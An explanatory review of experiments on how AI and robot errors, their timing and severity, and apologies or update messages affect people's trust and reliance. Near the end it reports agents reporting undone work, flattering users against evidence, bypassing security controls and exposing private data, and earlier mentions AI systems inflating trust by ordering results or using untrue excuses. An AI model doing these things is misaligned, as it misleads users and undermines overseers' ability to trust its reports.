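Missing evidence seems to be only one reason people keep rejecting advice. Gill and colleagues had people play rock–paper–scissors in sets of 50 rounds with help from an algorithm that looked for patterns in their opponent's play. Players made a provisional choice, saw the algorithm's advice, and then kept their choice or switched. After each round they saw the result of their decision and the result the opposite decision would have produced.

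Players followed the algorithm less after early errors and more after early successes. Those who rejected its advice in one round tended to reject it in the next, even though they could see what they would have won by following it. When players accepted the advice, their next decision depended more on how the round had gone.

This is weaker evidence about timing than an experiment that assigns people to early or late errors. The algorithm's mistakes depended on the opponent, so early errors may have been a sign that the opponent was hard to predict, which would be a good reason to rely on the algorithm less. Some players may also have preferred their own choices throughout, and would have repeatedly rejected the advice whether or not it had been wrong.

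*To Err Is AI!* (2024) offers another hint that early exposure to errors matters. It reports an experiment with 234 people on whether debugging an AI system would teach them when to rely on it. Debugging made them rely on the system less, and the paper suggests this may be because they saw its weaknesses early. But debugging also makes people concentrate on errors, which could reduce reliance no matter when they do it.

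### When users can adjust the predictions

Kim and colleagues found that the timing of the error no longer had a significant effect when users had more control over how to use the algorithm's predictions. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey had already reported in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. According to *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), being able to adjust a forecast makes people feel they can correct its errors.

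Apart from how it makes people feel, control could also hide a timing effect by letting people rely on the program partially. Suppose Ines and Tom are unbiased learners who would each get 70% of batches right without the program. If they have to choose between the program and their own work, they use the program whenever they estimate its reliability at more than 0.70. If they can blend the two, they give the program a weight equal to its estimated reliability divided by the sum of that estimate and 0.70.

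| | Estimated reliability | Forced to choose | Weight when blending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines before her early failure | 0.750 | Uses the program | 0.517 |
| Ines after it | 0.600 | Works alone | 0.462 |
| Tom before his late failure | 0.952 | Uses the program | 0.576 |
| Tom after it | 0.909 | Uses the program | 0.565 |

When they are forced to choose, Ines abandons the program after the early failure, and Tom doesn't change his choice after the late one. When they can blend, the weight she gives the program falls by less than 0.06 and his by about 0.01. A gap that small would be very hard to detect. In the flood experiment, the standard error for the difference between the two groups' immediate reactions was about three times as large.

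So an early error might damage people's opinion of an algorithm just as much when they have more control, but affect their behavior less. A study could test this by measuring both trust and reliance, with and without control. If the timing of the error affected trust equally in both conditions, control would have changed only how people acted on their trust.

### Trust and reliance in fourteen legal cases

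Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2024), in *The Trust Recovery Journey*, measured trust and reliance in the same people. Their 208 participants evaluated 14 legal cases, answering each one before and after seeing an AI system's advice. The system made an error either early or late in the series.

| Measure | After an early error | After a late error |
|---|---|---|
| Rated trust | Fell, then recovered quickly | Fell, then recovered quickly |
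| Reliance | Fell, then recovered | Did not fall significantly |

Kahr and colleagues conclude that late errors damage trust less and that trust recovers from them more quickly. They suggest that people build up trust while a system performs well, so they are more tolerant when it makes an error.

These results match those of Kim and colleagues in that an early error has the greater immediate effect on reliance, but they differ in how long the effect lasts. Kim and colleagues deliberately studied a substantial error, and a less serious one may be easier to get over. It is also puzzling that timing still appeared to affect reliance in the legal experiment, since participants could revise their answers after seeing the advice and so seemed to have a good deal of control.

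A statistically significant fall in one group and a non-significant fall in another don't establish that the groups differed. Suppose reliance fell by 10 percentage points after the early error and by 6 after the late one, with a standard error of 4 points for each fall. Only the early fall would be significant. But the difference between the falls would be 4 points, with a standard error of nearly 6, and could easily be due to chance.

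The quick recovery of trust is more surprising, because even an unbiased learner might not have recovered fully from a late error. Suppose a learner starts with a = 2 and b = 1, as Ines and Tom did, and sees one error in 14 cases. If the error comes on the fourth case, the estimate falls from 0.833 to 0.714, and the learner needs five good cases to bring it back to its earlier level. If the error comes on the tenth, the estimate falls from 0.917 to 0.846, and the learner needs eleven good cases, but only the four remaining cases are available, which would raise the estimate to 0.882.

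People who regained all their trust after an error on the tenth case would therefore have recovered faster than this learner, perhaps because they dismissed the error as a one-off. But the learner would finish less than four points short on a 100-point scale, and an experiment could easily miss a gap that small. The result is strong evidence against a large, lasting loss of trust in this task, but not against a small one.

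Kahr's doctoral thesis, *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), includes this experiment and others, among them a delivery-planning task with four sessions over two weeks. It also includes interviews with logistics professionals who had used an AI planning tool for several years. Kahr concludes that trust and reliance change in different ways over time. Some initial experiences anchored people's behaviour, so for a while they relied on the system too much or too little. As people became familiar with a system, they grew more tolerant of its errors.

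According to the thesis, this tolerance may not always be appropriate. Someone who has used a planning tool for years has good evidence about its past performance, but could be slow to notice that an update has made it worse.

### A severe false alarm on the last image

Freel and colleagues varied the severity of an error as well as its timing. They asked 364 people to imagine they were either a military operator looking for security risks or a social-media moderator protecting teenagers from harmful content. An AI system classified 14 images. After each classification, participants said whether they agreed and then learned the correct answer.

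Some participants saw no errors. The others saw one false alarm, in which the system flagged something harmless as dangerous. It came on the first image, on the last, or at a random point in between. The researchers had chosen severe and minor false alarms by asking 117 other people to judge a set of candidates. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 only after seeing all the images.

| When the error came | Average trust, severe error | Average trust, minor error |
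|---|---|---|
| First image | 2.98 | 3.24 |
| Random point | 3.05 | 3.27 |
| Last image | 2.72 | 3.30 |
| No error | 3.40 | 3.26 |

The people in the bottom row were split into "severe" and "minor" groups, but none of them saw an error. The 0.14 gap between the two groups' averages gives some idea of how much these averages can differ by chance.

Minor errors made no visible difference to trust, whenever they came. Severe errors reduced it, most of all when they came on the last image. Compared with the two no-error groups combined, trust was about 0.35 lower after a severe error on the first image and 0.61 lower after one on the last.

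An unbiased learner who started with a = 2 and b = 1 would finish at 0.941 after 14 correct classifications and at 0.882 if one of them was wrong. That difference equals about a quarter of a point on a scale from 1 to 5, whatever the timing or severity of the error. By this standard, people were too forgiving of minor errors and too harsh about severe ones. But trust also depends on what people stand to lose, and it makes sense to be warier of a system whose rare mistakes could kill someone.

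The evidence that a severe error does more harm at the end than at the start is weaker than these averages suggest. The two groups, of about 45 people each, differed by 0.26, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly zero to 0.53. In the military scenario, trust was significantly lower after a severe final error than in five other groups, but not significantly lower than in the group that saw a severe error on the first image. Among everyone who saw an error, the effect of timing was barely significant.

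Freel and colleagues found significant differences between groups only in the military scenario, where a severe final error lowered trust by 0.85 compared with no error. In the same comparison, the moderators' trust was 0.55 lower. That difference is not negligible, so the experiment does not show that timing matters in military work but not in content moderation.

The moderators' result was not significant because the researchers used a strict correction for multiple comparisons, which multiplies each p-value (the probability of a difference at least that large arising by chance) by the number of comparisons. Sixteen groups make 120 possible pairs, so the reported p-value of 0.34 was probably about 0.003 before the correction. The researchers' overall test also found no sign that the effect of timing differed between the two scenarios.

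People's comments did differ between the scenarios. Moderators who saw a severe error on the first image often said that their impression had improved. One said the system "went from bad AI tool to surprisingly really good AI tool". Military operators were more likely to stay cautious, because they thought a system that had made one serious mistake could make another.

Freel and colleagues warn that a designer could inflate trust by presenting a system's best results last. They also suggest that an AI system trained to maximise engagement might learn to do this without anyone intending it. They didn't test either possibility, but a user who judges a system by its last few results would be vulnerable to both.

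Severity here meant how serious an error's consequences would be. People might also judge an error by how easy it should have been to avoid. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), 577 people used an AI system that made errors on 10%, 30% or 50% of diagrams. They used it less when they saw more errors, but errors on easy diagrams did not reduce their use significantly more than errors on hard ones.

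### Several errors in a row

A single error can look like an accident, but several in a row suggest that something has broken. Wang, Lu and colleagues tested the effect of such runs with an automatic system for recognising CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to tell people from computer programs. The run came early, in the middle or late in the task, or did not occur. The system's average reliability was the same in every case.

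Runs of errors reduced trust even though they didn't make the system less reliable overall. Trust was significantly lower with a late run than with no run. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the peak-end rule, the idea that people judge an experience mainly by its most intense moment and its end. They recommend that developers avoid runs of errors and try to prevent them late in an interaction.

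However, a late run of errors can lower trust even when people remember the experience without bias. In the earlier example of a program that might have developed a fault, one bad batch raised the probability of a fault to 49%. A second bad batch immediately after it would raise that probability to about 99%, and the chance of the next batch being right would fall to about 6%. If a good batch had come between the two bad ones, the estimate would have mostly recovered before the second failure.

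Someone whose session ends with a run of errors therefore has good reason to think the system is broken now. Someone who saw the same run at the start has since watched the system work, and can reasonably conclude that the fault is gone. Both have seen the same number of errors, but they should expect the system to perform differently on the next puzzle.

Comparing a late run of errors with no run also does not show whether a late run is worse for trust than an early one. That would require a difference in trust between the late-run and early-run groups, which the peak-end explanation depends on.

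### Why ratings and reliance can disagree

Another experiment found that the timing of errors affected ratings, but found no effect on behaviour. In *When the AI is wrong* (Mesters, 2025), 197 people estimated the percentage of orange pixels in an image, which supposedly showed how much of a reactive substance was in a container at a chemical plant. They then saw an AI assistant's recommendation and gave a final answer. The assistant was wrong on 10% of trials, with the errors coming either early or late.

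Mesters expected the early error to do more damage to both perceived trustworthiness and reliance. Instead, people rated the assistant as significantly less trustworthy when the error came late, and the weight they gave its advice did not differ significantly between the groups. Mesters suggests that many participants may not have noticed the errors, but if hardly anyone had, the ratings shouldn't have depended on timing either.

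| Experiment | Errors | Ratings | Reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | A substantial error, early or late | Not part of the main result | Fell more, and for longer, after an early error |
| Kahr and colleagues | An error, early or late | Fell after both, then recovered | Fell significantly only after an early error |
| Freel and colleagues | One false alarm in 14 images | Lowest after a severe error at the end | Not part of the main result |
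| Wang and colleagues | A run of errors | Lower with a late run than with no run | Not part of the main result |
| Mesters | Errors on 10% of trials | Lower after a late error | No significant difference |

In this group of experiments, early errors reduced reliance more than late ones when timing affected reliance, but late errors appeared to lower ratings more when timing affected ratings. The point at which people gave their ratings may partly explain this difference. As on the robot course, when people give a rating at the end, their trust has had time to recover from an early error but not from a late one. Freel and colleagues' early-error group had 13 correct classifications in which to recover, and their late-error group had none.

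Trust can't have recovered as fully in that experiment as in the legal one, though, because people who saw a severe error on the first image still seemed to trust the system less than people who saw none. The difference might come from the severity of the error. It might also come from the baseline used for comparison, since returning to your own earlier level of trust is easier than matching the trust of someone who has never seen the system fail.

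People might keep relying on an algorithm after a late error because they have by then built up more trust than reliance requires, or because the error also lowers their confidence in themselves. Gill and colleagues cite an experiment in which bad advice from an algorithm lowered people's confidence in their own judgement as well as in the algorithm. Under Lee and Moray's rule, reliance depends on the difference between trust and self-confidence. If trust falls from 8 to 6 and self-confidence falls from 6 to 4, the difference stays at 2, so people will rate the algorithm lower but rely on it just as much.

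Early errors may not lower self-confidence in the same way. Someone who has received little advice has had fewer chances to make a mistake by following it, and may find it easier to blame the algorithm. None of these experiments tested that idea, and the tasks differ in so many other ways that the contrast between ratings and reliance could be a coincidence. If the contrast is real, a staff survey on the last day of an advice system's trial could reveal more about how the system performed in its final week than about whether people will keep using it.

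## Recovery after errors by language models and by advisers users cannot check

In most of the advice experiments, participants learned the correct answer after each recommendation, but people who ask a language model a question usually don't. They may spot a wrong answer on a subject they know, but later correct answers can rebuild their trust only if they recognise that those are correct.

### A wrong answer to the third question

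In *Mitigative Strategies for Recovering from Large Language Model Trust Violations*, Martell, Baweja and Dreslin (2025) of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory tested how a single early mistake affects trust in a language model. They showed 68 people a model's answers to 20 general trivia questions, with an error in the third answer. For each answer, participants rated its reliability and their overall trust in the model.

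Trust dropped immediately after the error and then recovered far more slowly than the reliability ratings. In their comments, participants still expressed distrust after the model had become accurate again.

Much of the gap between quickly recovering reliability ratings and slowly recovering trust may arise because the first rating concerns a single answer and the second concerns the model. Someone who knows that the fourth answer is right can call it completely reliable straight away, but their trust in the model should still take the wrong third answer into account. An unbiased learner would show the same gap, so it isn't evidence that people held the error against the model unfairly.

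People who rated the answers as more reliable also trusted the model more. Martell and colleagues take this as a sign that participants evaluated the answers critically and based their trust on what they found. But trust could also have influenced the ratings, at least on questions to which people didn't know the answer, because they would have had little to go on except their opinion of the model.

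### What a logarithmic recovery means

Martell and colleagues describe the recovery as logarithmic, meaning that trust rises by the same amount each time the number of correct answers since the error doubles. The second correct answer adds as much trust as the third and fourth combined, or the fifth through eighth combined.

Suppose trust stands at 70 out of 100 before an error and 40 just after it. The first correct answer brings it to 45, and each doubling then adds another 5 points:

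trust = 45 + 5 log₂(n)

where n is the number of correct answers since the error. The table compares this invented curve with an unbiased learner who starts with a = 2 and b = 1, sees two correct answers and then an error. The learner's trust was 80 before the error.

| Correct answers since the error | Logarithmic curve | Unbiased learner |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 66.7 |
| 1 | 45 | 71.4 |
| 2 | 50 | 75.0 |
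| 4 | 55 | 80.0 |
| 8 | 60 | 85.7 |
| 16 | 65 | 90.9 |
| 32 | 70 | 94.7 |

On the logarithmic curve, the first four correct answers recover half the loss, and the other half takes 28 more. The number needed also depends heavily on the size of the gains. If the first correct answer and each doubling added 4 points instead of 5, full recovery would take about 91 instead of 32. Participants in the trivia study saw only 17 correct answers after the error.

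The learner's recovery is also roughly logarithmic. Between the first correct answer and the sixteenth, each doubling of the number of correct answers adds between 3.6 and 5.7 points. So the shape of the curve isn't evidence of bias either. The length of the recovery could be evidence of bias, but as with the life-support aid, that depends on how much people trusted the model beforehand. A learner who began with a = 19 and b = 1, and so expected the model to be right 95% of the time, would need 21 correct answers to recover, more than the experiment provided.

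Martell and colleagues warn that early errors "may irrevocably damage" trust calibration and later adoption. Their experiment can't show that early errors do more damage than late ones, because no participant saw a late error. It also can't show that the damage is permanent. Trust that follows a logarithmic curve will eventually return to any level, because the curve has no ceiling, though users might give up before they see enough correct answers.

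The researchers also gave each participant one of three measures meant to help trust recover: confidence scores, an explanation of what the system could do, or a way to give feedback and exercise control. Trust recovered equally in all three groups, but without a group that received none of these measures, the comparison can't show whether all three helped or none did. The groups were also small, at about 23 people each if they were equal in size. For any single rating, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups only if that difference was at least about 0.8 standard deviations.

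### Answers people can check and answers they can't

Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024), in *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*, studied advisers whose work people can check only in part. They gave each of 300 people a set of 30 images, of either shapes or animals, that a simulated AI identified. Half the images in each set were familiar, such as circles or cats. The other half were shapes the researchers had invented, with names such as "Scleratice", or obscure animals such as the markhor.

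After seeing the AI's answer, participants said whether they thought it was accurate, and no one told them if they were right. Their judgments were correct 99.7% of the time for familiar shapes and 90.4% for familiar animals. For the unfamiliar images, they were right about half the time, no better than chance.

The AI was 80% accurate for the first ten images, 20% for the next ten and 80% for the last ten. The researchers assumed from earlier work that early mistakes reduce trust more, so they had the AI make no mistakes before the seventh image of either good phase. The study therefore doesn't test that effect. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 after each phase. During the bad phase, average trust fell from 3.94 to 3.20 for shapes and from 4.42 to 3.72 for animals.

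Participants used the answers they could check to judge the ones they couldn't. If the AI had just identified a familiar image correctly, the odds that they would accept its answer about the next unfamiliar image were about 1.6 times as high as if it had got the familiar one wrong. At that ratio, someone who accepted half the answers about unfamiliar images after a mistake on a familiar one would accept about 62% after a correct answer. For animals, the coefficient that Pareek and colleagues report implies a ratio nearer 1.8.

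This is a sensible way to learn about an adviser that is about equally good at both kinds of question, but it misleads people when the adviser is much better at one kind. An AI that is right about every common animal but few rare ones would earn trust on cats and dogs that it didn't deserve on markhors. One that was very bad on common animals but expert on rare ones would lose trust on the questions where people most needed its help.

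### Why unrecognised successes don't help

When accuracy returned to 80% and participants received no message about it, trust recovered only partly. Pareek and colleagues present this as a reason to look for other ways of restoring trust, but an unbiased learner's trust wouldn't have recovered fully either. Suppose the learner starts with a = 2 and b = 1 and counts only the five familiar images in each phase. The AI gets four right in the first phase, one in the second and four in the third. The learner's estimate falls from 0.75 after the first phase to 0.54 after the second, then rises to 0.61 after the third, regaining about a third of what it lost. The recovery is only partial because the estimate still includes the four errors from the second phase.

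The unfamiliar images don't affect this calculation because people couldn't tell which of the AI's answers were right. When people judge answers correctly nine times out of ten, they are nine times as likely to think an answer is right when it is right as when it is wrong. When they judge correctly only half the time, they are equally likely to think so in either case. Their impression then gives them no reason to change their estimate, so a correct answer leaves their trust unchanged.

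Recovery takes longer when a user can check only some of a program's work. As an unbiased learner, Ines needed three good batches after the early failure to bring her estimate of her program from 0.60 back to 0.75. If she can check only one batch in five, she will need about fifteen. If she can't check any, her estimate will reasonably stay at 0.60 however well the program works, because she has learned nothing new.

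The experiment doesn't test users who can't check any of the advice, because everyone could check half the images. The closest evidence is the colour-identification study by Rittenberg and colleagues, where people received no feedback and their trust in an improving aid kept falling even after it had become perfect. By contrast, the drivers whose trust returned fully after their car swerved could see that it was back in its lane. But recognisable successes may not be enough. Holland and Neyedli told people the correct answer after every trial, and trust in an improving aid still didn't rise.

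Users also have to recognise a failure before it can lower their trust. In *Interacting with fallible AI* (2025), 131 people sorted images with advice that became much less accurate for part of the experiment. Some sorted geometric forms by rules they had to work out, and others tried to tell photographs from AI-generated pictures. Reported trust rose after the advice had worsened and reported distrust fell, although the researchers had expected people to notice the bad advice and trust it less. One possible explanation is that many people couldn't tell good advice from bad in these tasks and became used to having it. A warning to stay sceptical and review each piece of advice made people's performance worse.

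### A message that changes which results count

Before the last phase of their experiment, Pareek and colleagues showed each of four groups a different message from the AI: an apology, a denial of responsibility, a promise to do better, or news that the underlying model had been updated. A fifth group saw no message. The AI was equally accurate for all groups in the last phase, so any difference in trust must have come from the messages or from chance. The table shows how far each group's final trust was above or below that of the no-message group, calculated from the differences the researchers report.

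| Message | Shapes | Animals |
|---|---|---|
| Denial | −0.24 | −0.34 |
| Promise | +0.04 | −0.03 |
| Apology | +0.32 | +0.26 |
| Model update | +0.71 | +0.72 |

The bad phase had lowered trust by 0.74 points for shapes and 0.70 for animals. News of an update raised trust by about the same amount, leaving it higher than after the first phase. The apology's effect is less certain. With 30 people in each group, its only significant advantage was over the denial, which some participants saw as an attempt to deceive them about mistakes they had watched the AI make. The promise made almost no difference. One participant said the promise made them strongly distrust the AI, because they had assumed it was already doing its best.

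Unlike an apology, the update message gives people a reason to set the old results aside, so its effect is not proof that words can replace good performance. An unbiased learner who believed the message would discard everything from the first two phases and start again with a = 2 and b = 1. Four correct answers out of five would then bring the estimate to 0.75, compared with 0.61 for a learner who had heard nothing. An apology may suggest that the AI's makers know about the problem, but not that they have fixed it.

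The AI was simulated, so no model had been updated. The message about an update matched what participants saw only because the researchers had arranged for accuracy to improve at the same moment. If accuracy had stayed at 20%, participants would soon have noticed that the claim was false, because the images were familiar. One participant trusted the AI again after its apology, then lost that trust when it failed to recognise a cow. Users who couldn't identify the images themselves would be much less likely to detect a false claim about an update.

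### Financial advice with and without an explanation

Han and Ko (2025), in *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory*, tested whether an explanation helps trust recover after an error. In their main experiment, 294 South Koreans who had invested in funds made hypothetical investment decisions over three rounds, with advice from either an AI or a human expert. For about two-thirds of participants, the fund recommended in the second round lost money. Half of them then read an explanation that covered causes, such as a decline in biotech shares, and gave guidance on diversification.

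The loss reduced trust by about 0.95 points on a seven-point scale, compared with people whose advice stayed good. Han and Ko conclude that explanations significantly helped trust recover, but the averages, which combine the AI and human advisers, don't support this.

| Second round | Trust after round 1 | Trust after round 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Bad advice, then an explanation | 4.50 | 4.75 |
| Bad advice, no explanation | 4.55 | 4.73 |
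| Good advice | 4.60 | 4.88 |

Trust ended above its starting level in every group, and the explanation changed the final rating by 0.02 points. With 97 people in each of the two groups that received bad advice, the data rule out the explanation raising the final rating by more than about 0.3 points.

The significant result comes from how the two groups' trust changed over the three rounds. Their trust was almost equal after the first and third rounds, so it must have differed mainly in the second. According to the described procedure, participants rated their trust in that round before they read the explanation, in which case the explanation can't have caused the difference. If they read it first, it may have reduced the loss of trust, but participants without an explanation caught up after a single round of good advice. In the published peer review of Han and Ko's paper, an anonymous reviewer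 made the related objection that explanation might not matter by the third round.

The experiment is therefore better evidence about the effect of one visible success than about the effect of explanations. Trust also recovered much faster than in the trivia study, perhaps because people don't expect every investment to make money.

### Apologies before any new successes

Measuring trust after an apology but before the adviser gives more advice would better isolate the effect of the apology. OwnYourAI's *Apologizing artificial intelligence* summarises two experiments that did this. People estimated weights from images or rated someone's attractiveness, with advice from an AI or a human expert. After a run of accurate advice, the adviser made a large error and then either did nothing or apologised.

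After the adviser made an error and apologised, the weight people gave to its advice fell by an average of 0.45 for the AI and 0.34 for the human expert. Someone whose first estimate was 20 kilograms away from the adviser's would therefore move 9 kilograms less towards the AI's figure than before the error, or about 7 kilograms less towards the expert's. A simple apology from the AI did not significantly restore people's reliance on its advice or their confidence in it.

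An apology that gave a cause worked better, but it restored only reliance, and only when people were estimating weights. Blaming something outside the AI, such as a lack of similar images in the information it had received, restored more reliance than admitting a limitation of the AI itself. This may be the same effect as the update message on a smaller scale. If the error came from an unusual image, people can infer little from it about how the AI will do on ordinary ones. The excuse would work equally well if it were untrue, which the summary lists as an ethical concern.

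Other work doesn't consistently favour shifting the blame. *Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors?* cites studies in which machines that took responsibility regained trust, and others in which doing so did not always help. *When Robots Say No* (2025) cites a review that found mixed results for robots' apologies, denials, promises and explanations. It also describes an experiment with repeated failures in which none of these fully restored trust, though the next failure may have come before trust had time to recover.

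Part of the disagreement may come from studies asking people about different things. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, an expressive apology after a robot's failure strongly restored people's ratings of its communication but only partly restored their ratings of its competence. The same apology will therefore look more effective on a questionnaire with more questions about communication. The 162 people in *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) generally preferred chatbot apologies that explained the error to rote or empathic ones, but preferring an apology doesn't necessarily mean trusting the chatbot's next answer more.

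Explanations after a failure may do more to keep people using a system than to raise their ratings of trust in it. In a 2026 experiment with 261 people, described by TU Dortmund, explanations and human-like responses to a conversational AI's failure restored rated trust about equally well, but significantly more people kept using the system after an explanation. Continued use gives the system a chance to rebuild a record of correct answers, provided people can tell which answers are correct.

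## Robots and AI agents that carry out whole tasks

Unlike an adviser whose wrong answer stays wrong, a robot or AI agent carrying out a whole task can make a mistake, recover from it and still finish. People then have to decide whether to count the mistake or only the result. Experiments with robots give some idea of how they decide. The evidence on AI agents comes from surveys, a small laboratory study and a good deal of data from real use, but none of it follows the same users from before a failure to after it.

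### Betting on a robot

Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, showed 326 people online videos of a robot arm whose task was to put a plastic water bottle in a bin. Before each video, participants bet $2 of their $10 payment on either the robot or a coin toss, and rated their confidence in that choice from 1 to 5. The researchers combined the two answers into a score from −5 (very confident in choosing the coin) to +5 (very confident in choosing the robot).

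The first video was different for each of eleven groups of about 30 people. One group saw the robot succeed, five saw it fail in different ways, and five saw it fail in one of those ways and then succeed in the same video. The table shows how much each group's score changed after that video.

| What went wrong | Failure only | Failure, then success |
|---|---|---|
| The robot pushed the bottle instead of gripping it | −3.40 | +0.23 |
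| It froze, then went back to its resting position | −2.46 | +1.60 |
| It put a marker pen in a mug | −1.68 | +1.13 |
| It put a stapler in the bin | −0.67 | +0.61 |
| It put a reusable thermos in the bin | +0.19 | +1.93 |
| Nothing | – | +1.31 |

Failing to grip the bottle damaged trust the most, and handling the wrong object damaged it much less. The evidence that the type of failure matters is fairly weak, though, because the p-value rose from 0.034 to 0.068 after a correction for multiple tests.

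People minded least when the robot binned the wrong object, even though throwing away someone's thermos does more harm than leaving a bottle on the table. The bets concerned only whether the robot would get the bottle into the bin next time, and a robot that bins a thermos has at least shown that it can pick something up and drop it in the right place. One participant who saw the stapler go in the bin wrote, "I know it is capable but not sure overall". Someone could sensibly bet on this robot and still not want to leave it alone in their kitchen. For this reason, Violette and colleagues call their score "perceived reliability" and not trust.

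Some participants also didn't realise that the robot had failed. Of those who saw it throw away the thermos, 42% thought it had succeeded, although the bottle was still on the table. This probably isn't the whole reason their confidence held up, because anyone who had bet on the robot then saw their balance fall by $2.

### When the robot recovers by itself

People who saw the robot fail and then succeed gained about as much confidence as people who only saw it succeed. The average gain was 1.10 points across the five failure-then-success groups and 1.31 points in the group that saw only a success. Violette and colleagues found no significant difference among the six groups (p = 0.543). They conclude that a success has the same effect whether or not a failure comes just before it.

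That conclusion is a little too strong. Based on the reported standard errors, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between 1.10 and 1.31 runs from about −1.7 to +1.3 points. People who saw only a failure ended up 2.9 points lower on average than those who saw plain success. The experiment might therefore have missed an effect of corrected failures that could have been more than half as large as the effect of uncorrected ones.

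An unbiased learner's estimate depends on whether they count attempts or finished tasks. Suppose they start with a = 2 and b = 1, as Ines and Tom did. If they count a failed attempt and a successful one, their estimate falls from 0.67 to 0.60. If they count one finished task, it rises to 0.75, as it would after a success with no failed attempt. The bets encouraged people to count finished tasks, because a bet on the robot paid off as long as the bottle ended up in the bin. People might count attempts instead in a setting where a failed attempt breaks something or wastes an hour.

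Everyone then watched the robot succeed twice more. By the end, 95% of participants chose the robot with a confidence of at least 3 out of 5. Every group's score was higher than before the first video, even in the groups that had at first seen only a failure. This final choice was hypothetical, with no money at stake.

Recovery looks much faster here than in the trivia study with a language model, perhaps because people initially expected less of the robot. One failure and two successes together raise an unbiased learner's estimate of the robot's success rate if that estimate started below two-thirds. Participants had never seen this robot before, so many may well have started below that level.

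People who had seen only a failure in the first video still finished with a lower average score (3.88) than everyone else (4.58). The failure may have had a lasting effect, but these groups had also seen one fewer success. The experiment can show that people get over an early failure, but because every failure came in the first video, it can't show whether they would get over a late one more easily.

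### Three failures in six puzzles

*Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026) studied what happens when a robot keeps failing. Each of the 54 participants worked beside a robot on six tangram puzzles, in which seven flat shapes have to fill an outline. The robot made no mistakes in the first puzzle but failed once in each of the second, fourth and sixth. It froze for 15 seconds while holding a piece, put a triangle where a parallelogram belonged, or failed to grip a piece and carried on as if it were holding it.

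Average trust fell from 6.66 on a seven-point scale after the first puzzle to 5.69 after the second, and then barely changed. Later failures may also have lowered trust. The third and fifth puzzles went well, but nobody rated their trust after those, so it could have risen after each one and fallen again after the next failure. The trust of an unbiased learner who starts with a = 2 and b = 1 and counts each puzzle as one success or failure would rise and fall in this way.

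| Puzzle | Result | Learner's estimate | Did participants rate their trust? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Success | 0.75 | Yes |
| 2 | Failure | 0.60 | Yes |
| 3 | Success | 0.67 | No |
| 4 | Failure | 0.57 | Yes |
| 5 | Success | 0.63 | No |
| 6 | Failure | 0.56 | Yes |

If we look only at the puzzles after which participants gave ratings, the learner's estimate also drops once and then hardly moves. But the failure in the fourth puzzle lowered it by 0.10 and the one in the sixth by 0.07, compared with 0.15 for the first failure. So the ratings could look flat after the first drop even if later failures still lowered trust by a fair amount.

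The robot failed in the same way all three times for 18 participants, while the other 36 saw each kind of failure once. According to the paper's abstract, repeated failures of the same type lowered ratings less, but the difference was not significant for trust (p = 0.36). Participants rated the robot as less intelligent when its second failure was of a new kind, but that difference had disappeared by the third failure. Tabatabaei and colleagues suggest that a recurring fault seems confined to one part of the robot, whereas varied faults make the whole robot seem unsound. This is plausible, but their data on trust don't establish it.

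Participants judged freezing to be the least serious of the three failures, although it was the second most damaging in the betting experiment. This is probably because the tangram robot started moving again and placed its piece, while the robot with the bottle abandoned its task. One participant said the tangram robot "just needed more time; it finished the task".

After a misplaced piece or a failed grip, people also trusted the robot more if it said something might have gone wrong, or if it explained and corrected the mistake, than if it carried on in silence. Apologies from advisers have had much less consistent effects. But a robot that ignores an obvious mistake shows that it can't detect its own failures, which is a further reason to distrust it.

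Language models that work with other models also have to decide how much to check a partner that has failed. In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Chen (2026) had models play a series of escape games in which checking a partner's answer cost a coin and relying on a wrong one could be fatal. The partner failed twice, either in the first two games or in the first and fifth. Claude Sonnet 4.6 aimed 57% of its checks at the partner's puzzle when the failures were adjacent and 24% when they were spaced out. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 were 53% and 37%. Both schedules had the same number of failures, and the spaced one had the more recent failure, so a simple count of failures can't explain the difference. But nobody told the models when the partner was wrong, so they may have been less likely to notice an isolated failure. The models also differed in whether two adjacent failures left them more suspicious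 when the failures came at the start of the series or in the middle. These findings are tentative because each combination of model and schedule had only ten runs. They cover only a few models and aren't evidence about people.

### Failures people have met and failures they have read about

With AI agents, researchers have mostly asked people about failures instead of staging them. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) uses Reddit posts to identify 23 ways agents let down the people who delegate to them. For example, an agent may ignore an instruction, run on without getting anywhere, or report work it hasn't done. The researchers left out cases in which an agent couldn't do the task, so their results concern how agents behave more than whether they get the right answer.

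They then surveyed 73 people who used agents often. Each participant read about five of the failures, with a short scenario for each. For each failure, participants said whether they had ever experienced it and rated how serious it was, how easy it would be to notice, and how likely they would be to delegate again.

Of 17 people asked about agents that give in to the user against the evidence, 15 had experienced this, and 11 of another 17 had seen an agent keep running without making progress. Only 5 of 17 had known an agent to bypass a security control, and 1 of 14 had known one to expose private information. Some failures may be more common than reported, because an agent can disable a safeguard without leaving any sign in the finished work.

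On five-point scales, people who had experienced a failure rated it 0.60 points less serious than people who had only read about it and thought it plausible, and they were 0.87 points more willing to delegate again. Mittal and colleagues compare this with an established finding about risky choices, that people give more weight to a risk when they read a description of it than when they learn about it from experience. If the same is true of agents, studies that ask people to imagine a failure will overestimate how much a real one would discourage them from delegating again.

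A simpler explanation, though, is that the sample excluded anyone who had given up on agents after a bad experience. All 73 participants still used agents, most of them very often, so those who had experienced a failure were bound to look forgiving. Even these participants, who could draw on memory, were predicting how they would respond to a written scenario, so the ratings didn't measure trust before and after a real event.

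Those memories may be incomplete. Before showing anyone the scenarios, the researchers asked participants to recall a time when an agent had failed them, and only 36 of the 73 described a specific failure. Nobody mentioned flattery, but of the 16 people later asked about it, 13 said they had experienced it. Unlike an unbiased learner, real users may judge their agents by the few failures that come to mind.

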